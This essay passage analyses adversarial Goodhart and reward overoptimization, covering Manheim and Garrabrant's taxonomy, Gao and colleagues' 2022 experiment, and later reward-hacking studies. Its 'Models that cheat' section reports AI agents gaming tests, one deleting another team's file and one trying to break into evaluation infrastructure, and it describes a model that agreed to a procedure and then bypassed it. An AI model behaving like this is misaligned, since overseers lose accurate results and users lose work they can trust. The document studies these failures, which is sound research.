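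## Adversarial Goodhart: the category left without a measurement

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, unlike Ashton's simulation, where the dog that pressed the barometer button misled only itself. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several sub-cases and give equations for some of them. The 2022 overoptimization experiment did not cover this category, and most later mathematical work on the problem appears under other names.

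### Misaligned agents and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents that act for their own reasons from agents the regulator has paid to act. In adversarial misalignment, the agent knows which proxy the regulator will select on and applies its own selection pressure first. It may push the system into an extreme region, add to the noise or intervene on a cause, so the damage always comes through one of the other three mechanisms. The version they model is Campbell's law, after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who warned that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it.

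The paid agents produce what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to kill. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the proxy that the regulator had overlooked, such as breeding. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises the proxy by selection alone.

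Manheim and Garrabrant give no example of the non-causal kind. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *new paper expanding on the goodhart taxonomy* had trouble picturing it and asked for one. One possibility is a hospital that receives a bonus for high surgical survival rates and therefore accepts only healthier patients. Its survival rate rises, although its surgery is no better and no patient is healthier as a result.

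The same reader described a grant-maker who favors proposals that promise practical applications, and researchers who write about applications but pursue only theory. The reader classified this as adversarial misalignment. It could equally be a normal cobra effect, because the funding gives the researchers a new reason to score well, and they raise the score directly through what they write. The label depends on whether the money changed what the researchers want, which nobody can tell from the proposals.

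Language models raise the same difficulty. In the cobra equation, the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus the regulator's proxy, which is also a fair description of training a policy by reinforcement learning on a reward model. All of the losses in the reinforcement-learning half of the 2022 experiment could be called adversarial if the policy counts as an agent, and none could if it doesn't, but the curves would be the same either way.

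### The Campbell model with numbers

The Campbell model has two equations:

regulator's proxy = regulator's goal + X

agent's proxy = agent's goal × X

X is whatever inflates the regulator's proxy without serving the goal. For example, a clerk might screen grant applications before the grant-maker ranks them by score. The grant-maker wants merit, but polish (X) also raises the score. The clerk wants one university to do well, so the clerk screens with a proxy that is high for polished applications from that university and unpolished ones from its rivals. When the grant-maker then picks the high scores, most of the unpolished applications drop out, leaving the polished ones from the clerk's preferred university.

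Manheim and Garrabrant assign no numbers, so suppose that the regulator's goal, the agent's goal and X are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. Over all states, the agent's goal and the agent's proxy have a correlation of zero, because a high product is as likely to come from two negative numbers as from two positive ones.

Now let the regulator keep only states where its proxy exceeds 2, about 8 percent of the total. In those states X averages 1.32 and its mean square is 2.32. The agent's goal is independent of both X and the regulator's cut-off, so the correlation is the average of X divided by the square root of its mean square, or 1.32/1.52, which is 0.87. A stricter cut-off strengthens the link:

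| States the regulator keeps | Share of all states | Correlation of the agent's goal and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 |
| Proxy above 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Proxy above 1 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Proxy above 2 | 8% | 0.87 |
| Proxy above 3 | 2% | 0.92 |

Manheim and Garrabrant state that the correlation is zero whatever the average of X, but this is true only when X averages zero. The covariance of the agent's goal and proxy equals the average of X times the variance of the agent's goal. If X averages 1, the correlation is 0.71 before the regulator selects anything.

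The correlation does not show what the agent gains or what the regulator loses. To find that, let the agent first discard every state in which its own proxy is 1 or less, and let the regulator then apply its cut-off of 2. The averages over the remaining states are:

| Who selects | Regulator's proxy | Regulator's goal | Agent's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator only | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0 |
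| Agent, then regulator | 2.75 | 1.01 | 1.25 |

The agent gains from its own selection only when the regulator selects afterward. The regulator loses about a quarter of its true gain, while its proxy rises slightly.

These figures are precise because the example specifies the spread of X, how strictly each side selects and, most importantly, what the agent wants, all of which the model leaves open. If the agent's goal were the same as the regulator's, the agent's screening would raise the regulator's average above 1.32. The model therefore does not determine even the direction of the effect without information about how the two goals are related. It also has no variable for the agent's ability, so it cannot be used to predict when an agent will begin to screen states in this way. A forecaster would need all of these quantities in advance, and Manheim and Garrabrant propose no way to measure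 any of them.

### Criticism and a second attempt

Critics on LessWrong found the category too broad to be very useful, since it covers nearly every way one party can mislead another. They also noted that it is defined differently from the rest. Regressional and extremal Goodhart have statistical definitions, and causal Goodhart arguably does too, but adversarial Goodhart depends on who is acting and what they want. It is hard to prove that categories defined in such different ways are exclusive or complete, and the mechanisms of adversarial misalignment show that this one overlaps with the others.

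Manheim largely accepted the point. He replied that the 2018 paper had clearly described adversarial Goodhart as less well understood than the other kinds and in need of more work, and he referred critics to his own attempt at that work. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorted failures among several agents into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | What happens | An example |
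|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system past a point that none would reach alone | Fleets in separate regions overfish a shared stock |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals waste resources competing | Scientists spend their time seeking grants instead of doing research |
| Adversarial optimization | An opponent exploits errors in the victim's model | A chess program chooses the openings its opponent plays worst |
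| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | People post false reviews |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the system the victim relies on | Someone alters the labels on training data |

The first two kinds require no hostility. In Manheim's threshold model, each agent adds to a total that benefits everyone until it passes a limit, after which the whole total counts as a loss. With a limit of 10, ten agents that contribute 1 each share a benefit of 10. If one of them raises its contribution to 1.1, the outcome is −10.1. None of them can predict this, because each observes only its own contribution. The model would make precise predictions if the limit were known, but Manheim notes that people often discover such limits only when something fails.

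Another of Manheim's models comes closer to a usable prediction. The victim's proxy is noisier in some states than in others, and an opponent that can see the noise steers the victim towards the noisier states. Manheim does not calculate the loss, but it follows from the shrinkage formula for normal variables. Suppose the victim picks the best of 100 options, and the goal and the noise each have a variance of 1. The proxy gain is 3.55 and the true gain is 1.77. If the opponent triples the variance of the noise, the proxy gain rises to 5.02 and the true gain falls to 1.25. Anyone who measured the new noise could predict both figures without knowing that an opponent had caused it.

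This agrees with the main lesson Manheim drew from the project, that every failure among several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The 2018 paper on multiple agents lists the regressional kind, both extremal kinds and the causal kind as single-agent failures, but not the adversarial kind. On this account, the adversarial category describes who caused a loss, and the other three are needed to measure its size. Manheim admitted that he had been less successful than he hoped at clearing up the confusion.

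In the paper on multiple agents, Manheim expected these failures to get worse as systems became more sophisticated, but he gave no date or rate. Poker is his running example of strategic play, and near the end he writes, "We do not know when the card sharks will show up". He also repeats the Campbell model with slightly different symbols, without correcting the mistaken claim that the correlation is zero whatever the average of X.

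### An exemption for weak models

Gao and colleagues needed a definition that fitted a language model, and wrote that adversarial Goodhart "occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy." This is narrower than the 2018 definition in one respect, because it requires manipulation and not only a conflict of goals. They considered their own models too weak to do this, but thought it entirely plausible that later systems could, and advised caution in extrapolating the scaling laws.

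In their list of future work, Gao and colleagues wrote that adversarial Goodhart might be especially important, or "associated with phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper." This is the closest the 2022 paper comes to a forecast about the category. The wording suggests an abrupt change in the shape of the trends but also allows for no change. They give no level of capability at which to expect the break, and no test for whether a given model has reached it.

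An example cited by Gao and colleagues suggests that the exemption was less secure than it looked. A robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. It was much simpler than a GPT-3 model and had presumably formed no plan to deceive anyone, yet it earned approval by exploiting a weakness in how people judged it. If this counts as active manipulation, a policy does not need to be powerful to manipulate a proxy. Otherwise, the definition depends on something like intention, which they did not try to measure.

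The experiment's design also excluded this failure. The gold model's score was correct by definition, so a response that misled the gold model would have counted as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting does not capture a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people really want.

No published study seems to have measured adversarial Goodhart under its own name since then, although such a study would be easy to miss because the behavior has so many names. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) may come closest. It assigns one class of exploits in a set of recorded agent runs to the adversarial category and leaves the labeling of individual runs to future work. Labeling every run would only give a count, and a measurement of adversarial Goodhart would also have to show how much of the loss in true performance came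 from the agent's manipulation.

Other recent authors find it more convenient to classify by what the policy exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) arranges reward hacking by level, from surface features such as length up to the evaluator and then the surrounding tools and tests. Researchers can usually agree on whether a model changed a test file, even if they disagree about whether it had goals of its own.

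*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites the four categories and concludes from the wider literature that the gap between proxy and true reward is a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. The Campbell example supports only part of this conclusion. The proxy and the cut-off stayed the same, but the regulator's true gain fell from 1.32 to 1.01 because an agent had chosen which states the regulator would see. The agent's motives made no difference once its selection rule was fixed, but a forecaster who knew the proxy perfectly but not that rule would have overestimated the gain by about 30 percent.

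### The same problem under other names

Computer scientists and economists have well-developed models of how people respond to a measure. In strategic classification, a decision-maker announces a rule, and the people it applies to change their data at a cost. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 600. A loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and raising a score without becoming a better risk costs $25 a point. Everyone up to 20 points short of the cut-off will pay to reach it. The model therefore predicts a gap in scores between 580 and 600 and a cluster at exactly 600. The lender can restore the original selection by moving the cut-off to 620, but applicants whose original scores were between 600 and 619 must then pay to get a loan.

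A survey of scores could quickly refute this forecast. The forecast is quantitative because the model describes agents by a benefit and a cost, both of which someone can estimate beforehand. Hennessy and Goodhart used the same type of model to derive a bias of t/c for applicants who manipulate their data. Manheim knew of this research and mentions Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's work on strategic behavior as a possible way forward, but he built his own models without costs.

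Performative prediction is more general and covers any case in which publishing a prediction changes the outcome, with or without an adversary. Suppose 10 percent of borrowers would default if the lender expected no defaults, and each percentage point of expected defaults raises interest rates enough to cause another half point of defaults. A lender who starts by expecting none and updates the forecast after each round observes 10 percent, then 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20. If each point of expected defaults caused more than one point of real ones, the forecasts would never settle. Whether they settle therefore depends on the strength of the response, which the lender can estimate from two rounds of data.

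*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a related idea to AI systems. It starts from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the AI version, the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the many dimensions of an output's quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. A parameter λ sets how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real priorities, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing behavior with and without evaluation.

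Suppose the designer values accuracy and clarity equally, the evaluation rewards only clarity, with the same weight the designer gives it, and quality in each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is half and half. With λ at 0.5, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into clarity, and total quality falls 5 percent below the ideal. With λ at 0.9, it puts 99 percent into clarity, and total quality falls 23 percent below the ideal.

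Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into a dimension the evaluation misses, and generally puts in less. Their further claim, that an index for each dimension predicts whether the agent will overinvest in it, is too strong. They say that overinvestment follows whenever the reward weights a dimension more heavily than the designer does, but effort is limited, so the agent's allocation depends on how the dimensions compare. For example, a designer might value three dimensions equally, while the reward doubles the weight of one, multiplies the weight of another by ten and ignores the third. With λ at 0.5 and the same square-root rule, the dimension with the doubled weight gets 7 percent of the effort, far less than its ideal third.

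A second theorem concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If one pair in ten interacts, 20 tools create at least 39 dimensions and 100 tools at least 595. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool then covers at most 51 percent of the dimensions with 20 tools and 17 percent with 100. Wang and Huang infer that the same model should neglect unevaluated qualities more when it has more tools, and they suggest testing this by varying the number of tools. Their prediction gives only the direction of the effect, and it relies on the cost of evaluation, not on any of the four categories.

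Wang and Huang reach something like adversarial Goodhart only at the end. They conjecture that an agent below some capability threshold works within the evaluation it is given (the Goodhart regime), while an agent above it benefits from spending part of its effort making its output harder to evaluate (the Campbell regime). The name "Campbell" is confusing because the agent in the 2018 Campbell model exploits the regulator's measurement without changing it.

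The threshold lies where the return on degrading the evaluation equals the return on doing the work. Wang and Huang argue that such a point must exist, because the first units of work are extremely valuable to a weak agent and extra work is worth less and less to a strong one. They acknowledge that the proof is incomplete, because they have not shown in general that the two returns cross only once. They also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off.

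The conjecture is more specific than the 2022 warning because it gives a reason for the break and describes a possible shape, in which the designer's benefit rises with capability and then falls. It doesn't give a value for the threshold. Calculating one would require knowing how much an agent can degrade evaluation with a given amount of effort, and nobody has a curve relating the two.

### Models that cheat

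The 2022 exemption does not cover current models. The security startup Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to the public in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

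Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found similar behavior in July, in tests of cybersecurity skills. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. According to a Chinese press report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the rates ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent of 475 runs. AISI's counts are lower bounds, because they come from an automated monitor that may miss cases.

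AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability across developers and concluded that the way a company trains a model matters a great deal. The cheating rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent, differences small enough to be chance. Gray Swan's results suggest the same, since one of the strongest available models cheated least. These findings count against using general capability alone to predict when manipulation will begin, as the 2022 exemption did. They do not refute Wang and Huang, because most of the cheating consisted of shortcuts rather than attempts to make work harder to evaluate.

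It is less clear that the cheating is adversarial Goodhart. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended route, and applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent." When testers asked about such actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged an action, they often described it as allowed, so they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules rather than set out to manipulate anything.

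Some of the behavior involves no contest over a measure. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Free space is a poor proxy for a well-run cache, and the agent pursued it too literally. Regressional, extremal or causal Goodhart could describe that failure as well as adversarial Goodhart does.

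The best fit is an incident at AISI. A configuration error had made one task impossible, so the model under test could succeed only by attacking the measurement. It tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert. This meets Gao and colleagues' definition on any ordinary reading. It also meets the 2018 definition if one accepts that the model wanted a success and the testers wanted an accurate result.

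The cheating rates do not show whether the 2022 scaling laws fail, because the laws describe a whole curve over d and each published rate describes a finished model at one unknown value of d. The later studies of overoptimization curves do not show this either. Rafailov and colleagues used a summarization task, which offers few chances to tamper with the evaluation. Beigi and colleagues followed a model as it learned to game coding tests, but they plotted its performance against training steps rather than d.

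Cheating might also leave the laws intact. Suppose that a fixed share q of a policy's responses cheat, and that these are worth no more than the starting policy's average. The gold reward under the reinforcement-learning law becomes

R(d) = (1 − q) × d(α − β log d)

which is the same law with both coefficients smaller by the same factor. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak would fall from 1.79 to 1.78 at Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate and to 0.67 at its highest, but it would stay at the same d. A researcher who fitted the curve would see no break, and on Gao and colleagues' reading would attribute part of the loss to regressional Goodhart because α had fallen. The law would fail only if q changed with d. To find out whether it does, someone would have to record the cheating rate and the gold reward together at many points in a single training run.

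## Did the categories guide the research or label its results?

Gao and colleagues left adversarial Goodhart for future work and used the other three categories to interpret curves they had already fitted. How much it matters that the curves came first depends partly on an old dispute in the philosophy of science. The published record also contains some evidence of the experiment's origins.

### Prediction and accommodation

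Philosophers of science call a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if someone had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why people tend to value predictions more. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another writes down the same list before the first toss, and the first 99 entries turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth entry more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person presumably has a method that works.

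Peter Lipton's explanation is that scientists who already know a result may fudge a theory to fit it. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Scientists who make such a change may not notice how forced it is, so others have reason to be suspicious.

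Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching the random errors in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine Penny Predictor, who forms a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data first. Penny cannot have overfitted data she did not use, but her advantage disappears if one can inspect both theories and score them for fit and simplicity. Under the Akaike information criterion, the score they use, an extra adjustable coefficient is worth having only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

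On the opposing view, only the logical relation between theory and data matters. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds in its favor, and that those grounds make it more credible. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall also denies that the time order matters, but he explains why a fit made afterward often counts for less. If physicists use interference fringes to calculate the wavelength of sodium light, those fringes cannot also show that light is a wave. The physicists could support the wave theory by using the calculated wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment.

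The 2022 paper contains both kinds of work. Gao and colleagues were in Penny's position for the best-of-n law, because they chose the formula before they had any data beyond n = 1,000. They were in Annie's position for the reinforcement-learning law, as they later said. They did not deceive anyone about this, unlike a scientist discussed in *State of the field* (2013) who falsely claims to have predicted data she had already gathered.

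Worrall's argument is more relevant here than overfitting, because attaching category names to the coefficients changes neither the fit of a curve nor its complexity. The measured fall in gold reward fixed the value of β, so the same fall cannot also show that β measures extremal Goodhart. The taxonomy could also fit either result without adjusting, since a gold reward that kept rising would have suited regressional Goodhart and one that fell suited extremal Goodhart.

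Manheim and Garrabrant cannot have built their categories to fit the curves, which appeared four years later. But nobody can derive the curves from the categories alone. The derivation also needs a link between a category and a coefficient, and the link in the paper is an interpretation of coefficients that Gao and colleagues had already fitted. If Keynes is right, the link is no worse for coming late, but the curves should still follow from it. They do not, because the same category names would suit a curve with a different formula and a different peak.

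### The case for guidance

The taxonomy was available by March 2018, when MIRI publicized it, more than four years before the overoptimization paper. Gao and colleagues knew it well enough to apply it to other people's work. In their survey of related research, they describe a 2019 study of overfitting in reinforcement learning as closely related to causal Goodhart. However, this shows only that they knew the taxonomy when they wrote the paper, and they may not have known it when they designed the experiment.

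The term "overoptimization" is weak evidence that the taxonomy had an earlier influence on the 2022 experiment. Manheim and Garrabrant begin their abstract with the term, which they define as using a metric so heavily that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", and this is close to what the experiment measured. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already discussed over-optimization without citing the taxonomy, and Gao and colleagues took their KL formula for best-of-n from that paper.

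Gao and colleagues' interpretation of their results is better evidence that the categories guided the research, because they did more than label the results. Their formula for regressional Goodhart implied that the gold reward would rise steadily, and the data contradicted this. But the paper gives no sign that anyone expected a steady rise before seeing the curves. In the post announcing the paper, leogao derives the forecast about retraining from "our functional form" and a few extra assumptions, and uses the category names only to say which losses would shrink.

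The taxonomy also supplied one of the eight items in the paper's list of limitations and future directions, which is to explore adversarial Goodhart empirically. The other seven, such as testing other environments or more policy sizes, are in ordinary experimental terms. The taxonomy therefore gave some guidance, but for experiments that Gao and colleagues had not done.

They also hoped for work "further bridging conceptual and empirical alignment research". Researchers with this hope could well design an experiment with a theory in mind, but the introduction presents the experiment as a way to develop theory, since measuring the effect "could aid in the development of theoretical models of Goodhart's law". The announcement links the fitted curves to the taxonomy, but it also suggests that further study of policy size might bear on models of inner optimization, the idea that a trained network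 could itself contain a process that searches for ways to reach a goal.

Categories can also affect research without yielding any numbers, because someone who has learned four ways a proxy can fail may think to check for each of them. If that happened here, we would expect to see it in what the researchers chose to vary. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy, the amount of training data, the size of the policy, the optimization method and the KL penalty, none of which isolates a category.

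A footnote reports that they also tried sampling the preference labels, so that chance played a part in which response the gold model marked as better, but "observed noisier results." They then made the labels deterministic. Random labels would have been worth keeping in a study of regressional Goodhart, because they give direct control over one source of noise in the proxy. Dropping them was sensible for a study that aimed to fit clean curves.

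### The case for labeling afterward

Stiennon and colleagues had measured a rise and fall in quality two years earlier, with human judges. They trained a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, an automatic score that compares a summary with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

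Stiennon and colleagues explained that the reward model had limited capacity and had seen only a small number of comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries. They used a KL penalty partly to stop the policy from producing summaries too different from those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues later gave much the same explanation for β and called it extremal Goodhart. Stiennon and colleagues had already made the diagnosis and applied a remedy without using that term.

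The 2020 paper also includes two of the variables in the later experiment, the reward model's size and the amount of training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent. They did not optimize a policy against each of these models to see how the peak moved. Gao and colleagues took roughly that natural next step once they had replaced the human judges with a gold model.

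In April 2022, OpenAI described how to make such measurements in *Measuring Goodhart's law*. The post sets out the two quantities to compare, the average true reward and the KL divergence from the starting distribution, and recommends best-of-n for "empirical studies of Goodhart's law". It includes a best-of-n example from WebGPT, a language model that answers questions using a web browser. The post treats Goodhart's law as a single phenomenon and doesn't mention the four categories.

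Gao and colleagues credit other parts of their method to similarly practical work. They took the setting from InstructGPT and the procedure for estimating best-of-n averages from the WebGPT paper. They cite a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, on training a helpful and harmless assistant, for the idea of treating KL divergence as a squared distance. When a LessWrong reader asked why they had measured optimization by KL divergence, the answer was mostly "because this is what prior works use".

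That answer is firsthand evidence about one choice, but there is less evidence about the study as a whole. The stated aims are the two in the introduction, predicting safe limits and helping theorists. Neither the paper nor leogao's announcement says what first prompted Gao, Schulman and Hilton to do the experiment, and neither gives the taxonomy as a reason.

The abstract and introduction mention only Goodhart's law in general, and the four categories first appear in the discussion, after the results. This is limited evidence that the categories only labeled the results, because scientific papers conventionally put interpretation in the discussion, whatever order the ideas came in. The taxonomy may also have influenced the research despite the earlier measurements, since it could have led a researcher who knew about the 2020 curves to want better ones.

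### How researchers use the taxonomy

One use for the categories was sorting known cases. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a LessWrong post, suggests taking a collection of examples of Goodhart's law and assigning each to a category as a "simple project idea". In August 2019 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar published a mapping of this kind, "Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's law". Specification problems arise when the objective that designers give a system differs from what they want. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the four categories as background to a series of real-world case studies.

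Gao and colleagues cite Krakovna and Kumar's post in a list of theoretical models of Goodhart's law and reward hacking. The post gave them a precedent for mapping a set of problems onto the categories. They could easily have written their own mapping in 2022 without having considered the categories when they planned the experiment, but the precedent does not show that they did.

None of the five 2026 papers reviewed here takes a hypothesis from the taxonomy. Three cite it as background: Aouad and colleagues' derivation of a limit from the amount of training data, Wang and colleagues' forecast of the effects of reward-model edits, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*. The other two use it to label finished material. The sample gives only some idea of whether the taxonomy has become a source of hypotheses, because it is small and not random. It combines search results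 for the taxonomy's authors and category names with studies of closely related problems.

In one of the labeling papers, Belenky and colleagues assign classes of exploits in recorded agent runs to the categories. They also built a reward-hacking detector that doesn't use those labels. They trained it on three yes-or-no facts about each run: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it did so through an exploit, and whether someone had told it to cheat.

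The other is in Shin's *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which examines whether AI models follow instructions about how to do a task. For example, a user might ask a model to open 50 files one at a time. Under the default wording, six models failed to follow the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then bypassed it each time.

Shin's first theorem concerns training with a reward that depends only on a model's text. A model that follows the procedure gets the same reward as one that writes the same words without following it. Shin says this makes the gap inevitable, which is too strong, because equal rewards do not favor breaking the procedure. Shin calls the result a case of regressional Goodhart in the introduction and again after the theorems, but the theorem does not depend on that label.

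The label is also a poor fit. In the simple form of regressional Goodhart, a higher proxy score still brings some improvement, but less than the score suggests. Complete agreement followed by no compliance looks more like causal Goodhart, because the model produces the usual sign of compliance without the behavior that should cause it. Shin could not have predicted from either label that compliance would be 97 percent when the task was to record a reason for each decision and 4 percent when it was to mask private data before analyzing it. Shin explains that difference with Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work.

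A sample of five can easily miss papers that took a hypothesis from the taxonomy. If a fifth of all papers citing it did so, a random sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time. Three more papers list the taxonomy in their references: *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) and Majka and El-Mhamdi. A reference list entry shows only that the authors knew of the work, so these three do not belong under any of the headings.

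In at least two cases outside the sample, researchers did start from a category. Ashton built the 2020 barometer simulation around causal Goodhart, and in 2024 Wen and colleagues assumed regressional Goodhart to derive how a reward model's accuracy should affect the gold reward. The taxonomy can therefore lead to experiments, which makes it more plausible that it influenced the 2022 experiment. In both cases, however, the researchers had to add a specific model before they could test anything.

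Wang and Huang's recent conjecture about a capability threshold rests on a qualitative distinction of their own, between agents that work within a fixed evaluation and agents that degrade it.

Other authors have retold or extended the research on overoptimization without using the four categories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents the 2022 result simply as a form of Goodhart's law. It advises developers to check a system with held-out human judgments and safety tests as well as the reward model's score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI. It relies on mathematical results about when strong optimization makes the proxy and the true goal negatively correlated, and concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without characterizing the gap between the two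 mathematically. Labeling the gap regressional or extremal would not provide that characterization.

### What the record can establish

The documents show that Gao and colleagues knew the taxonomy by October 2022 and credited the main parts of their method to other work. The documents can't show what the three discussed while planning the experiment. A researcher who read the taxonomy in 2018 might have become interested in Goodhart's law because of it but had no reason to cite it when explaining the choice of KL divergence. It is equally possible that someone suggested the mapping while the paper was being written.

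From the paper, it seems somewhat more likely that Gao and colleagues used the categories to label their results than to guide the research, mainly because no experimental condition isolates a category and because they abandoned the random labels. Neither fact is strong evidence, since researchers often drop a condition for practical reasons even when a theory interests them. A dated proposal or research log could show that the categories guided the research if it named one before the first runs and described an experimental condition chosen to isolate it.

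Philosophers of science usually separate how someone arrives at an idea from the grounds for accepting it. If all three authors said that the taxonomy had inspired the whole study, that would settle how the study originated and give Manheim and Garrabrant credit for a fruitful suggestion. The values of α and β would still come from fitting curves to data, and the successful forecast at n = 60,000 from one of those curves.

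## What a predictive use of the categories would have required

Gao and colleagues forecast the gold reward at n = 60,000 from a fitted curve. To forecast it from the categories instead, they would have needed a measurable variable for each category and a rule that assigns cases before anyone knows the outcome. The categories would also have had to imply different curves. The researchers would have needed a way to switch off each mechanism and a stated result that would count against it.

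### Why each requirement matters

A category without a variable cannot enter an equation. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, show how much a variable can add. They model a reinforcement-learning run as a damped spring, in which the average reward settles towards a final level. The stiffness k measures how strongly the reward returns to that level, η is the learning rate, and μ is the fraction of each update that carries over into the next. If the algorithm refreshes the policy that generates responses every s steps, the model implies that training becomes unstable when

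kηs > 1 − μ

With kη = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, for example, training should become unstable once s exceeds 10. Ghosh and colleagues found the threshold where they expected it in a simple simulated problem, using a stiffness they had measured separately. They have not yet tested the threshold in a language model.

Without a rule for assigning cases to categories, researchers can choose the category after seeing the result. Belenky and colleagues define regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure, which is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. They classify a request for maximum test coverage that produces trivial tests as extremal, and a request for unit tests that produces tests written without the usual care as causal. An agent that writes empty tests could fit either category. Gao and colleagues likewise use answer length as an example of both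 extremal and causal Goodhart.

The categories must also imply different curves, or an observed curve can't be evidence for one category over another. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, for example, the curve depends on how thick the error's tail is, but normal and thick-tailed errors would both count as regressional Goodhart in the broad sense.

Switching a mechanism off shows whether its supposed share of the loss disappears. The researcher must also say beforehand what result would count as failure. Otherwise, they can attribute any departure from one category's forecast to another category, as happened when Wen and colleagues tested the shrinkage formula.

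### One design worked through

Nobody seems to have published a plan that meets all five requirements, but it is possible to write one for an experiment with a gold model and a proxy.

| Category | Measure beforehand | Forecast | Switch off by | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Correlation of proxy and gold scores | A straight line with a stated slope | Averaging many proxies that differ only by chance | The slope does not follow the correlation |
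| Extremal | Proxy error on unfamiliar answers | A peak at a stated d | Training the proxy on such answers | The peak stays where it was |
| Causal | Effect of editing one feature | A stated gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Using best-of-n only | No gap |
| Adversarial | Ability to find an exploit | A break at a stated model size | Closing the loophole | No break, or the same break without the loophole |

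Suppose the researcher samples answers from the starting policy, scores them with both models and finds a correlation of 0.7 among answers to the same prompt. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the shrinkage formula forecasts that the gold reward will rise 0.49 times as fast as the proxy score. The researcher writes this down with a margin of error, runs best-of-n and observes 0.30. The remaining 0.19 is more than regressional Goodhart in its normal form can explain. (With each score in its own standard deviations, the forecast would be 0.70 and the observation 0.43.)

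The 0.19 may not be due to extremal Goodhart, because noise with a different distribution could also produce it. The researcher can look for rare, large errors in the original sample, but a sample of ordinary answers may contain too few to distinguish the two explanations.

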